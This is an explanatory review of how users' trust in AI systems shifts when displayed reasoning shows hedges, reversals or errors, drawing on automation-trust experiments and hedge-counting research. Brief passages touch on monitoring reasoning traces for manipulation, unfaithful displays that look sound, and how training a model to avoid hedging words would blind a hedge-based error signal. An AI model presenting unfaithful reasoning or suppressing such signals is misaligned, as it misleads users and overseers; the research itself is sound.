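# How trust changes when an AI system's displayed reasoning shows mistakes or hesitation

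## What reasoning displays show and how trust in them is measured

Many AI systems now write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, and many products show users some of that text. It can contain doubt, changes of direction and mistakes. A user who sees these may trust the system less than one who sees only the answer, even when the answer is right. Or the user may get better at judging which answers to accept, and return to the system more easily after a wrong one. The effect depends on what the user sees, whether the answer is right and how the researcher defines trust.

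Researchers call such systems reasoning models. An ordinary large language model, a program trained to continue text, starts on its answer straight away. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of the reasoning model R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that an ordinary model may include some working in its answer but tends to follow a single approach and cannot go back if that approach fails. A reasoning model first generates text, sometimes at great length, in which it breaks the problem up, tries a solution, checks it and perhaps drops it for another. Developers produce this behaviour mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

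Training of this kind does not by itself make the text easy to read. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's preliminary version of R1, switched between languages and was often hard to follow, and the company added further training stages partly to fix this. Marjanović and colleagues found that even the finished R1 would reach an interim solution and then re-examine it several times, often without trying anything new. So some of what looks like hesitation to a reader is just how these models work through a problem.

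### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

A reasoning trace is the unedited text a model generates before its final answer. Many products instead show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened and tidied version of the trace. An after-the-fact explanation starts from the finished answer and gives reasons for it. A reasoning display is whatever part of this material the user sees.

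A raw trace, a summary and an explanation can come from different models, even when they accompany the same answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used all three in an experiment where school-leavers judged answers to hard science problems. DeepSeek's R1 produced the answers and raw traces, a small OpenAI model summarised the traces, and another DeepSeek model, V3, wrote explanations arguing for R1's answers.

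A display is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer. An unfaithful display can still be clear, sensible and even correct in every step. Researchers who study users generally do not assume that displays are faithful.

### What products show

OpenAI introduced o1, the first model to show how much this kind of training could achieve, in September 2024, and hid the raw trace from users. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives several reasons. The company wanted to be able to read traces for signs of bad behaviour, such as manipulation of the user. This required leaving the trace untrained on its content rules, and the company did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Users saw a model-written summary instead.

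DeepSeek did the opposite with R1 in January 2025 and showed the trace to everyone for free. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story*, a column published the week R1 alarmed the American technology industry, called the decision a surprise hit. It compared the effect to having an assistant who explains, before starting, what they think you want and how they plan to do it. The column considered R1's price and Chinese origin bigger causes of its success than the display, and nobody had measured how much the display contributed. But the display did make the trace part of the product's design, when before it had mostly been a by-product of a training method.

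OpenAI responded within weeks, in February 2025, by giving ChatGPT users a fuller account of its o3-mini model's reasoning, though still not the trace itself. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, reported that an extra processing step removed unsafe content, simplified complicated passages and translated the text into the user's language. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had written that showing everything would help competitors train their own models on it, but that heavy users wanted to see it. Some of those users complained at once that they still had only a summary. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company justified the change partly by users' reports that understanding the reasoning "helps build trust in its answers". That claim is about how much users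 trust the answers, and it leaves open whether they come to trust the right answers more than the wrong ones.

The companies still differ in late 2026. Their guides for software developers show what each makes available:

| Company | What a developer can obtain | What arrives without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary, written by a different model from the one that reasoned | On current models, no reasoning text |
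| OpenAI | A summary, on models that support it | No reasoning text |
| Google | A summary of the model's "raw thoughts" | No summary |
| DeepSeek | The trace itself, in a separate field beside the answer | The trace, when thinking mode is on |

Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text of the reasoning, and OpenAI also withholds it. Google says developers can view the full thinking process in two of its testing tools. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the field that contains the reasoning trace. The company's V4-Pro model has been available in its app and on the web since August 2026.

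These rules apply to developers, who decide what their users see, so the same model can display its reasoning quite differently in different apps. In the companies' own products, Palod and colleagues describe summaries as the usual form at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some products also show brief progress notes in place of reasoning. Anthropic, for example, has a beta setting that returns only the short updates some models write between actions. Raw traces may also be growing less complete, since OpenAI's Astra does more of its reasoning outside readable text, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026).

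This limits what any one experiment can establish. Findings from people who read R1's full traces apply more directly to DeepSeek's users than to someone who sees four tidy sentences in ChatGPT.

### Hedges, reversals and errors

Suppose a user asks what a customer will pay for an €80 coat with 20% off and then a further 10% off the reduced price. The shop charges €5 for delivery if the price after both discounts is below €60, and nothing otherwise. Here is an invented trace:

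> Discounts of 20% and 10% make 30%, so the coat costs €56. Wait, the second discount comes off the reduced price. 20% off €80 leaves €64, and 10% off that leaves €57.60. I think delivery depends on the discounted price, though I may be misreading. €57.60 is above the limit, so delivery is free. The customer pays €57.60.

The correct total is €62.60. The trace contains all three kinds of exposure that matter here.

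A hedge, or stated uncertainty, consists of words or numbers that a system uses to indicate that it may be wrong, such as "I think ... though I may be misreading" or "I am 70% sure."

The sentence that begins with "Wait" is a visible self-correction, in which the user can see the system withdraw something it has written, in this case the €56. Self-correction inside a trace, before the final answer, is called backtracking. Marjanović and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark it in DeepSeek's models. A system can also correct itself after it has answered, for example by taking back the €57.60 in its next message, but the user may already have ordered the coat by then.

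The false statement that €57.60 is above the limit is an exposed reasoning error, meaning any false, missing or contradictory step that the user can see, whether or not the final answer is right. If the trace had misstated the limit as €65, the model would have added the €5 and reached the correct answer of €62.60 from a false premise. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted both kinds of error, wrong calculations and false premises, in reasoning that reached correct answers, and asked people to find them.

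The wording of a hedge or a reversal draws attention to it, but nothing in the wording marks an error, so readers have to spot it themselves. In the coat example, the reasoning includes a hedge about a correct step and a reversal that fixes a mistake, but the step that makes the final answer wrong shows no sign of doubt. A user who skims for signs of doubt would check the wrong steps.

The type of display also affects how much of this readers see. A summary of this trace might read, "I applied the two discounts in order and then checked the delivery rule." That is a fair outline of what happened, but it omits the hedge, the reversal and the error. An explanation written afterwards would probably begin with the €64 and never mention €56.

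### Right and wrong answers, with and without visible trouble

If "visible trouble" stands for any of the three kinds of exposure, and the answer can be right or wrong, there are four cases:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean reasoning** | The user can safely accept | Nothing warns the user |
| **Visible trouble** | The user may reject or recheck a good answer | The user has a reason to check |

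A display that shows trouble before wrong answers will generally show some before right answers too, and the user cannot tell these apart while reading. Judging the display only on the wrong answers, where most people would presumably want a sign of trouble, therefore misses its effect on the right ones. If trouble appears before ten wrong answers and thirty right ones, a user who rejects all forty avoids ten errors but loses thirty good answers, while a user who checks all forty keeps the good ones but spends time checking.

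Users often learn only later whether the answer was right. A programmer may know within a minute, when the code fails to run. A customer finds out about the delivery charge at the checkout. Someone who asked about medieval history may never find out, and will count a smooth wrong answer as a success for the system. Trust can therefore change twice, once when the user reads the display and again when the result comes in, and a questionnaire filled in straight after reading measures only the first change.

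### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust here means an attitude, the user's belief that the system can be depended on. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate statements on a scale. Reliance is what the user does with the output, whether accepting, checking or rejecting it. The two often go together, but not always. A user with little trust may accept an answer because there is no time to check it, and a user with a good deal of trust may still check a figure before putting it into a tax return. For this reason, Lim and colleagues measured people's trust separately from their willingness to verify.

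Trust ratings can also stay high when they should not. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw each answer in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine explanations. They also cite Schemmer and colleagues, who argued for measuring reliance on correct advice and on incorrect advice separately.

Trust is calibrated when it is higher where the system is right and lower where it is wrong. For reliance, a simple measure of the same thing is discrimination:

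*discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted*

A hypothetical system gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Under display A, users accept 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Under display B, they accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 52.5 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
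| Wrong answers accepted | 22.5 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| All answers accepted | 75 | 75 |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 50 points |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 30% | 16% |

Users accept 75 answers under each display, so counting only acceptances would show no difference between the two. But users of A accept 22.5 wrong answers, as many as expected if they had chosen at random, while users of B accept 12.

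The last row of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of the answers a person judged correct that were in fact wrong. It is useful for estimating how often an accepted answer will be wrong, but it also depends on the system's accuracy. If the system had been right 95 times in 100, false trust under display A would have been only 5%, even if users had behaved exactly as before and still shown no discrimination between right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues guarded against this by giving every participant four right answers and four wrong ones. However, people do not normally use a system that is wrong half the time, and they may well be warier of one that is.

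Their participants also judged each answer correct or incorrect instead of acting on it, and earned a small bonus for every judgement they got right. This is a reasonable stand-in for reliance, but someone who marks an answer "correct" in a study has less to lose than someone who uses it to file a tax return.

Discrimination also doesn't determine which display is better for a given purpose. Suppose users of a display C accept 55% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Discrimination is 50 points, the same as under B. Users of C accept only 1.5 wrong answers, but they reject 31.5 right ones, compared with 7 under B. That trade-off might be good for drug doses, but it would make no sense for film recommendations.

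## Failures without an explanation

Users who never see an AI system's reasoning still sometimes discover that an answer was wrong. To judge how much visible doubt or a visible mistake reduces trust, we need to know how much a wrong answer reduces it when no reasoning is shown. Much of the evidence predates language models and comes from experiments with automated aids, which are programs that search for targets, forecast results or recommend a decision while a person makes the final choice.

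Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

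When students learned why the aid might err, however, they trusted it more and relied on it more. The explanation helped good aids keep the trust they deserved, but trust and reliance increased "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The explanation told people why the aid might err in general, not why it had reached a particular wrong verdict. Telling them that a shadow can have the outline of a person would be an explanation of this kind. A reasoning trace would show the steps by which the aid mistook a particular shadow for a soldier. The result therefore supports telling users about a system's weak points more directly than it supports showing them its reasoning.

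### The argument for explaining failures

The result suggests a general argument, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. When people see an error and no cause for it, they take it as a sign that the system is unreliable in general.
2. When they know the cause, they expect trouble only where that cause is present.
3. So an explained failure costs less trust than an unexplained one.

This argument could be wrong, because people might disregard a single error, or its cause might seem so silly that knowing it lowers trust further. Even if the conclusion is true, losing less trust is an improvement only if the system deserved that trust.

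### How far one error spreads

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's errors. In three of its five studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

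The first study had 361 participants. Some watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made their own forecasts with the same feedback, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus over ten more rounds would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

The model's forecasts earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People who had seen only their own mistakes were not significantly less confident in their own forecasts than the control group.

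Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's and human forecasts saw the model do better. In the four studies that included a comparison group, people who had seen the model do better were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four. Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it even in the airline studies, where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model.

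Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm. Some of the lost confidence may have been reasonable. The model's forecasts for the business students missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who had expected the model to be precise learned otherwise by watching it. Choosing the human is harder to defend, because people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most bet on the human.

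Earlier research offers a partial explanation. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to take manual control otherwise. People might therefore rely on themselves when they trust both equally. But algorithm aversion also appeared when Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

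These participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount, so the studies do not isolate the effect of a single error. Experiments that track trust from one event to the next come closer to doing so. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that a failure lowered trust by more than a success raised it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same imbalance among people who supervised a technical process with an aid for diagnosing faults. Some imbalance makes sense, since one failure by an aid that is nearly always right is more informative than one more success. But people also lost less trust after errors that did no harm, although a harmless error is about as good a sign of unreliability as a harmful one.

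Distrust can also spread beyond the system that failed. Ross (2008), in a thesis at the University of Central Florida, found that the reliability of one aid biased people's trust in another and their reliance on it.

People can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err even if they did not dislike algorithms at the outset. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people generally prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and they treat the shift towards human judgement after a visible error as one set of findings in a mixed literature. The students who searched for soldiers also began with a good opinion of their aid, and trust that starts high can fall further.

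Trust in generative AI may fall less after errors than the term "aversion" suggests. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram. Bids averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

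Someone who accepted those success rates and cared only about expected winnings would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. The actual bids are hard to compare with these figures, because participants had to write the prompts and may have doubted their own ability to do it. But the difference between the groups is informative, since four extra errors lowered the average bid by 6 cents, while the expected-winnings calculation implies a drop of 20 cents. Participants treated errors as evidence about the tool's general reliability, but they did not dismiss the tool. The experiment had no group that saw ten successes, so it can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

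### Why a known cause might help

The idea that people lose less trust after a failure when they know its cause comes from attribution theory, the social psychology of how people explain behaviour and events. Fritz Heider, who founded it in the 1950s, distinguished causes inside a person from causes in the situation. For example, a student may fail an exam because they lack ability or because a fire alarm interrupted it.

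Harold Kelley later proposed that people choose between such explanations by comparing cases. They consider whether the student usually fails, whether the student fails other subjects too, and whether everyone else in the room failed. Bernard Weiner added that people's expectations depend on how stable the cause seems. They expect more failures if they blame low ability, but not if they blame the fire alarm.

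Suppose the soldier-detecting aid raises a false alarm. If the user has no other information, the obvious explanation is that the aid is bad at its job, which would apply to every slide. If the user knows that shadows confuse the aid, they can attribute the error to shadows instead and keep trusting the aid on slides without them.

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) separates trust based on a system's performance from trust based on how it works and on what it is for. An explanation gives people a basis for trust besides the system's record of successes and errors. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) draws on research into trust between people, where explaining the cause helps after a failure of competence but a failure of integrity requires a different response. Errors by an AI system usually look like failures of competence, so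 an explanation should help after them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this argument can establish. Suppose an aid is equally likely to be good or poor, where a good aid errs on 10% of slides and a poor one on 40%. A quarter of the slides contain confusing shadows, and both kinds of aid do worse on those. Because the two kinds are equally likely at the start, the chance that an aid is poor after one error is

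*poor aid's error rate ÷ (poor aid's error rate + good aid's error rate)*

with both rates taken from the kind of slide in question.

| What the user knows | Good aid's error rate | Poor aid's error rate | Chance that the aid is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid made an error | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| The error was on a slide with shadows | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| The error was on a clear slide | 2% | 36% | 95% |

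Learning about the shadows makes the error less damaging to trust, since good aids often fail there too, while learning that the slide was clear makes it more damaging. The 80% for an unexplained error is the average of the other two figures, weighted by how often each kind of error happens. So for someone who reasons perfectly, if knowing the kind of slide makes some errors less damaging, it must make others more damaging.

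If an explanation of a failure raises trust whatever the cause turns out to be, it is persuading people more than informing them, unless they also learn something else reassuring from it, such as that the makers understand the fault.

The calculation is also a reason to test whether people get better at telling the aid's right verdicts from its wrong ones, rather than whether their average trust rises. If knowing the cause narrows people's distrust, they should become warier of the aid on slides with shadows and more willing to accept its verdict on clear ones. Dzindolet and colleagues found a general rise in trust and reliance, which is compatible with this but doesn't show it.

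### When the cause looks foolish

The last row of the table describes an error on something easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested the effect of such errors in an experiment where people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. For some participants the aid missed targets that were easy to see, and for others it missed only difficult ones. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They apparently reasoned that an aid that missed easy targets would also be bad at finding difficult ones.

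That inference is sound for people, who can usually do easier tasks if they can do harder ones. It is less safe for machines, which can fail at tasks people find trivial and succeed at ones people find very hard, but people seem to make it anyway. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged a system less accurate after an error on an "easy" task than after one on a harder task.

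Their own experiment did not find the expected effect on use. In half of the groups the tool failed on the simplest diagrams, and in the other half on the most complex. Average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. But failures on the simplest diagrams did significantly more damage to participants' answers on a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be. This could mean that mistakes on easy tasks hurt people's opinion of a system more than their use of it, at least when they can earn money by using it.

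Anthis and colleagues suggest another reason. Failing on every simple diagram is odd, but people can notice the pattern and work around it. On this view, a clear pattern of errors can partly substitute for an explanation. They also found signs that errors on easy tasks put off people who rarely or never follow AI news, though this came from an exploratory analysis and needs a proper test.

Displayed reasoning can make a failure look foolish when the result alone would not. In the earlier coat example, the system promised free delivery, but the customer had to pay €5. A customer who saw only the total may assume that the shop's rules are complicated. A customer who also read the trace would see that the system judged €57.60 to be above a €60 limit. That is a trivial comparison to get wrong, so this customer has better grounds to doubt the system's next answer.

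Even a correct method can disappoint people once they see it. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) links the effect of disclosure on people's use of advice to the algorithm's complexity. Someone who imagined a sophisticated analysis may think less of the advice after learning that it came from a simple average.

A foolish cause can reduce trust only if the user notices that it is foolish. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), on the explanations that automated cars give their passengers, argues that ordinary people can often spot wrong explanations of driving, because they can see the road and know how to drive. They are less able to spot wrong medical explanations. The same paper cites a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-expert users tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believed the system anyway. So the same flawed explanation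 might reduce an expert's trust and reassure a beginner.

### When the explanation excuses too much

An explanation can also create unwarranted trust. The soldier experiments are the clearest case, and an experiment with a similar task had a similar result. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants who were told how often an automated target recognition system raised false alarms trusted it more than those who were not told. But trust was no lower when the false alarm rate was high than when it was low.

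The lack of a difference isn't a mistake in itself, because the two versions were equally accurate overall and differed only in the type of error they tended to make. More notably, trust rose whichever rate people heard, which suggests that the disclosure itself reassured them more than the figure did.

Attribution theory can also explain this. A cause outside the system gives users a reason to excuse its errors, but they usually can't check how many of the errors it explains. If an aid fails on slides with shadows and also on many clear ones, shadows explain only some of its errors. A user who blames shadows for all of them will trust a poor aid.

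The explanation may also be wrong. Suppose the customer with the coat hears that the system sometimes misreads delivery rules, when it actually compared two numbers incorrectly. The customer will check delivery charges but accept the next bad comparison in a tax calculation. This is one reason it matters whether a display is faithful.

*What Did My Car Say?* cites earlier work in which trust was hard to achieve when the system performed poorly, even with explanations designed to encourage trust. Users who keep seeing bad results presumably stop accepting reasons for them, but that may take a long time if they seldom learn which answers were wrong.

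### The same failure with and without its reasoning

*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* cites numerous studies in which people trusted a system more when they knew its inner workings or logic. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) cites a more relevant result, that unexpected behaviour reduced trust in a system less when the system explained its decisions.

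A direct test would show people the same bad output with and without the reasoning that produced it. Dietvorst and colleagues and Anthis and colleagues showed people errors but never explained them. Dzindolet and colleagues compared errors with and without an explanation, but the explanation was general rather than specific to each error. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision game with an intelligent assistant. The experiment varied both how many errors the assistant made and whether explanations appeared. The paper treats explanations as a way to persuade users to take advice, so it focuses mainly on whether people accept a recommendation, not on how they react once they know it has failed.

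The closest match among these older experiments is in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), although it did not involve AI reasoning as such. Students in an online course graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or careless graders. The 103 learners in the analysis had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

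Each learner saw one of three versions of the result, chosen at random. The shortest gave the grade and its source, the learner's peers. A longer version added a paragraph on how the algorithm corrected for graders' bias and accuracy. The fullest version also showed the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Learners then answered four questions, which Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

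| What the learner saw | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and how the algorithm works | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The grade, how the algorithm works and the individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

When learners saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others. The paragraph explaining the algorithm closed this gap, but adding the individual grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail may have confused people, since ratings of how well they understood the system were lower than with the paragraph alone. Alternatively, it may have drawn their attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to their disappointing grade.

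Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not vary reliably with the amount of information. Kizilcec suggests that people look closely at it mainly when a result surprises them. If users of AI systems do the same, those who read a reasoning display most closely will often be those who already suspect a mistake.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the argument. Some of these learners had probably overrated their essays, so a disappointing grade was not necessarily wrong, and the study does not show whose trust was justified. The helpful paragraph explained the grading but also presented the algorithm as a correction for unfair graders. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well people understood the grading, which an explanation might improve without increasing trust. The sample was also small, with 103 people spread over six groups,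 and the study did not measure what they went on to do.

The fullest version is also an imperfect stand-in for a reasoning trace. It showed other people's grades and how they were adjusted, whereas a trace shows a system's own attempts at a problem, including those it abandons. But this is the only one of these experiments that compared people who got the same kind of bad news and saw either the result alone, a short account of the method or the detailed workings. Trust was highest with the short account, which is some reason to expect that a summary and a full trace could affect trust differently after the same failure.

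## What a model's hesitation says about its answer

The reasoning used to calculate what an error reveals about the soldier-detecting aid also applies to what a hedge reveals about an answer. How far a reader should lower their trust depends on the hedge's diagnostic value, meaning how much more often the system hedges when it is wrong than when it is right. If a system hedges equally often in both cases, its hedges are no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Whether people actually respond to hedges and reversals in proportion to their diagnostic value is a separate question.

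### From a hedge to a chance of error

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is easiest to use here with odds. The odds of error are the number of wrong answers for each right one, so a 20% chance of error means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is

*odds of error after seeing a hedge = odds of error before × (share of wrong answers with a hedge ÷ share of right answers with a hedge)*

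The ratio in brackets is the diagnostic value.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model got every question twice, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and noted whether each contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Nobody had asked the models to say how sure they were.

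The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a ratio of about 2.2. The study's percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| **Not hedged** | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |
| **All** | 651 | 518 | 44.3% |

Before looking for a hedge, a reader would put the odds of error at 518 to 651, or about 0.8. A hedge multiplies these odds by 2.2 to give about 1.8, which is a 64% chance of error. Hedges were missing from 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of right ones, so the absence of a hedge multiplies the original odds by 0.85 and lowers the chance of error to 40%.

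A hedge should therefore have raised a reader's estimate of the chance of error by about 20 percentage points, while the absence of one should have lowered that estimate by only 4. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would have accepted 89% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. That 14-point difference makes hedging somewhat useful as a filter, but far from reliable.

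Researchers often summarise a sign like this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the sign marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for a useless sign to 1 for a perfect one. Hedging scored only 0.56, mainly because about 70% of such pairs are ties, in which either both answers have a hedge or neither does.

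The same hedge also means less when it comes from a better system. If the diagnostic value stayed at 2.2, the chance of error would be:

| Share of all answers that are wrong | After a hedge | Without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% | 17% |
| 44% | 64% | 40% |

If a system is wrong once in twenty answers, its hedged answers are still right about nine times in ten.

How well hedging signals a wrong answer also depends on whether the question is complete. When it was, the models hedged in 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, a ratio of 2.7. When the key detail was missing, they hedged in 27.3% of wrong answers and 16.4% of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. Their answers to these incomplete questions were also wrong more often (52% against 39%), so hedging was a weaker guide where readers needed it more. In about a third of these cases, the models asked what the user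 meant or declined to answer. When they did answer, only 27 of 471 answers stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

Even trained raters can disagree about what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues treated "likely" as an ordinary qualification, and their two raters agreed only moderately until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The researchers also ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the raters looked for hedges in short answers rather than in reasoning traces.

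### Counting hedges in a trace

A long trace has much more room for hesitation than a short answer. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, describe a way to turn that hesitation into a score:

1. Four language models each list words that people use when they are unsure and words they use when they test an answer. The method keeps the words that recur across runs and models and removes any that are far in meaning from the rest. The hedge list includes "possibly", "maybe" and "presumably", and the list of checks includes "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".
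2. The method then adapts both lists to the model under study. It takes 90 of that model's traces and collects phrases of up to three words that appear in at least nine of them. A program that represents meaning as numbers compares each phrase with the two lists. Phrases that are clearly closer to one list join it, and the method discards the others.
3. For each new trace, the method counts the matches and computes a ratio:

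*hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges ÷ (number of checks + 1)*

The added 1 avoids division by zero. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. A trace without hedges scores 0 however many checks it contains. Checks lower the score because checking can resolve a doubt, but the method only counts words and doesn't measure whether a check was any good.

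The full SELFDOUBT score also uses a confidence percentage that the model gives with its answer. The method converts both measures to standard deviations from that model's average, then combines them so that higher confidence raises the score and a higher ratio lowers it.

Pandey and colleagues tested the method on seven models and 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer. Hedging in traces looks like a far stronger sign of whether an answer is right than hedging in short answers, but traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. That estimate follows from the paper's reported improvement, which implies that the models were right about 80% of the time overall.

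Hedges appeared in roughly 95% of the traces behind wrong answers and 70% of those behind right ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. A hedge was therefore weak evidence against the answer, while a trace without hedges was good evidence for it. The reverse was true of short answers, where hedges are rare and so more informative when they occur.

Counting hedges and checks predicts whether an answer is correct better than noticing whether there are any hedges. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the models' own confidence percentages, and combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.79. The length of the trace alone scored 0.70. A program can count hedges and checks instantly, but few people would do so while reading.

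How much a reader can infer from a trace without hedges also depends on the model. More than half of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges, compared with 4% of those from the small model Qwen3 4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven such traces in 775, and three of them led to answers that the benchmark marked wrong. A reader used to Claude's traces would find hedges in almost all of Gemini's. The Claude and Gemini texts were summaries of the traces, and the ratio worked somewhat less well on summaries (0.73) than on full traces (0.77). However, the summaries and full traces came from different models, so summarising may not be the reason.

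One annotator re-examined the 54 hedge-free traces that were marked wrong and attributed 46 to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. That would put the accuracy of hedge-free traces above 99%, but nobody re-examined the traces with hedges, so the original 96.1% is the fairer figure for comparison. The method could also fail if a developer trained a model to avoid hedging words, since every trace would then be hedge-free whether or not its answer was right.

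### Which kinds of hesitation go with failure

Hesitation may be common on hard problems whether or not the model's answer is right. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 960 traces that Nemotron-4B, a small model, produced for 30 competition mathematics problems. Longer traces were less accurate and contained more of everything, including hesitation, so the researchers compared rates of hesitation per 100 words among traces of similar length.

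The measure of hedging counted "wait", "hmm" and "not sure", so it included some backtracking. These markers appeared about 0.5 times per 100 words in both right and wrong traces, so their diagnostic value was close to 1. Repeated calculation separated the two much better. Among the shortest traces, the wrong ones rederived numbers 14.6 times per 100 words and the right ones 4.9 times. Remarks that something "can't be right" or "is impossible" were also more common in wrong traces, but the difference was smaller and they were rare in both.

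The paper's figure of 4.1 to 4.3 times as many markers in wrong traces refers to abandonment, in which the model drops one approach for another, rather than to hedging. The paper's appendix attributes the difference to the single word "alternatively". The paper counts abandonment per trace rather than per 100 words, so wrong traces may have more markers partly because they are longer.

These results conflict less with SELFDOUBT's better ones than they first appear to. SELFDOUBT covered questions that ranged from easy to very hard, and a model that hedges more on hard questions will also hedge more on the ones it gets wrong. Among competition problems that are all difficult, hedging loses much of its value as a sign of error. SELFDOUBT also counted different words and did not divide its counts by length.

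A contradiction in the trace may even be a good sign if the model resolves it. Lee and colleagues trained models with a method that rewards stretches of reasoning that lead to a correct interim answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. Compared with a model trained by an existing method, the new one abandoned approaches 41% less often but noted contradictions 13% more often. Its average accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 58.1% for the other model.

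On one geometry problem, a model with standard training tried eight substitutions and ran out of space. A model with the new training reached four contradictions, traced them to a misunderstanding of how two circles touched, and got the right answer. But the averages don't prove that contradictions help, because on one of the four tests contradictions became more common while accuracy fell.

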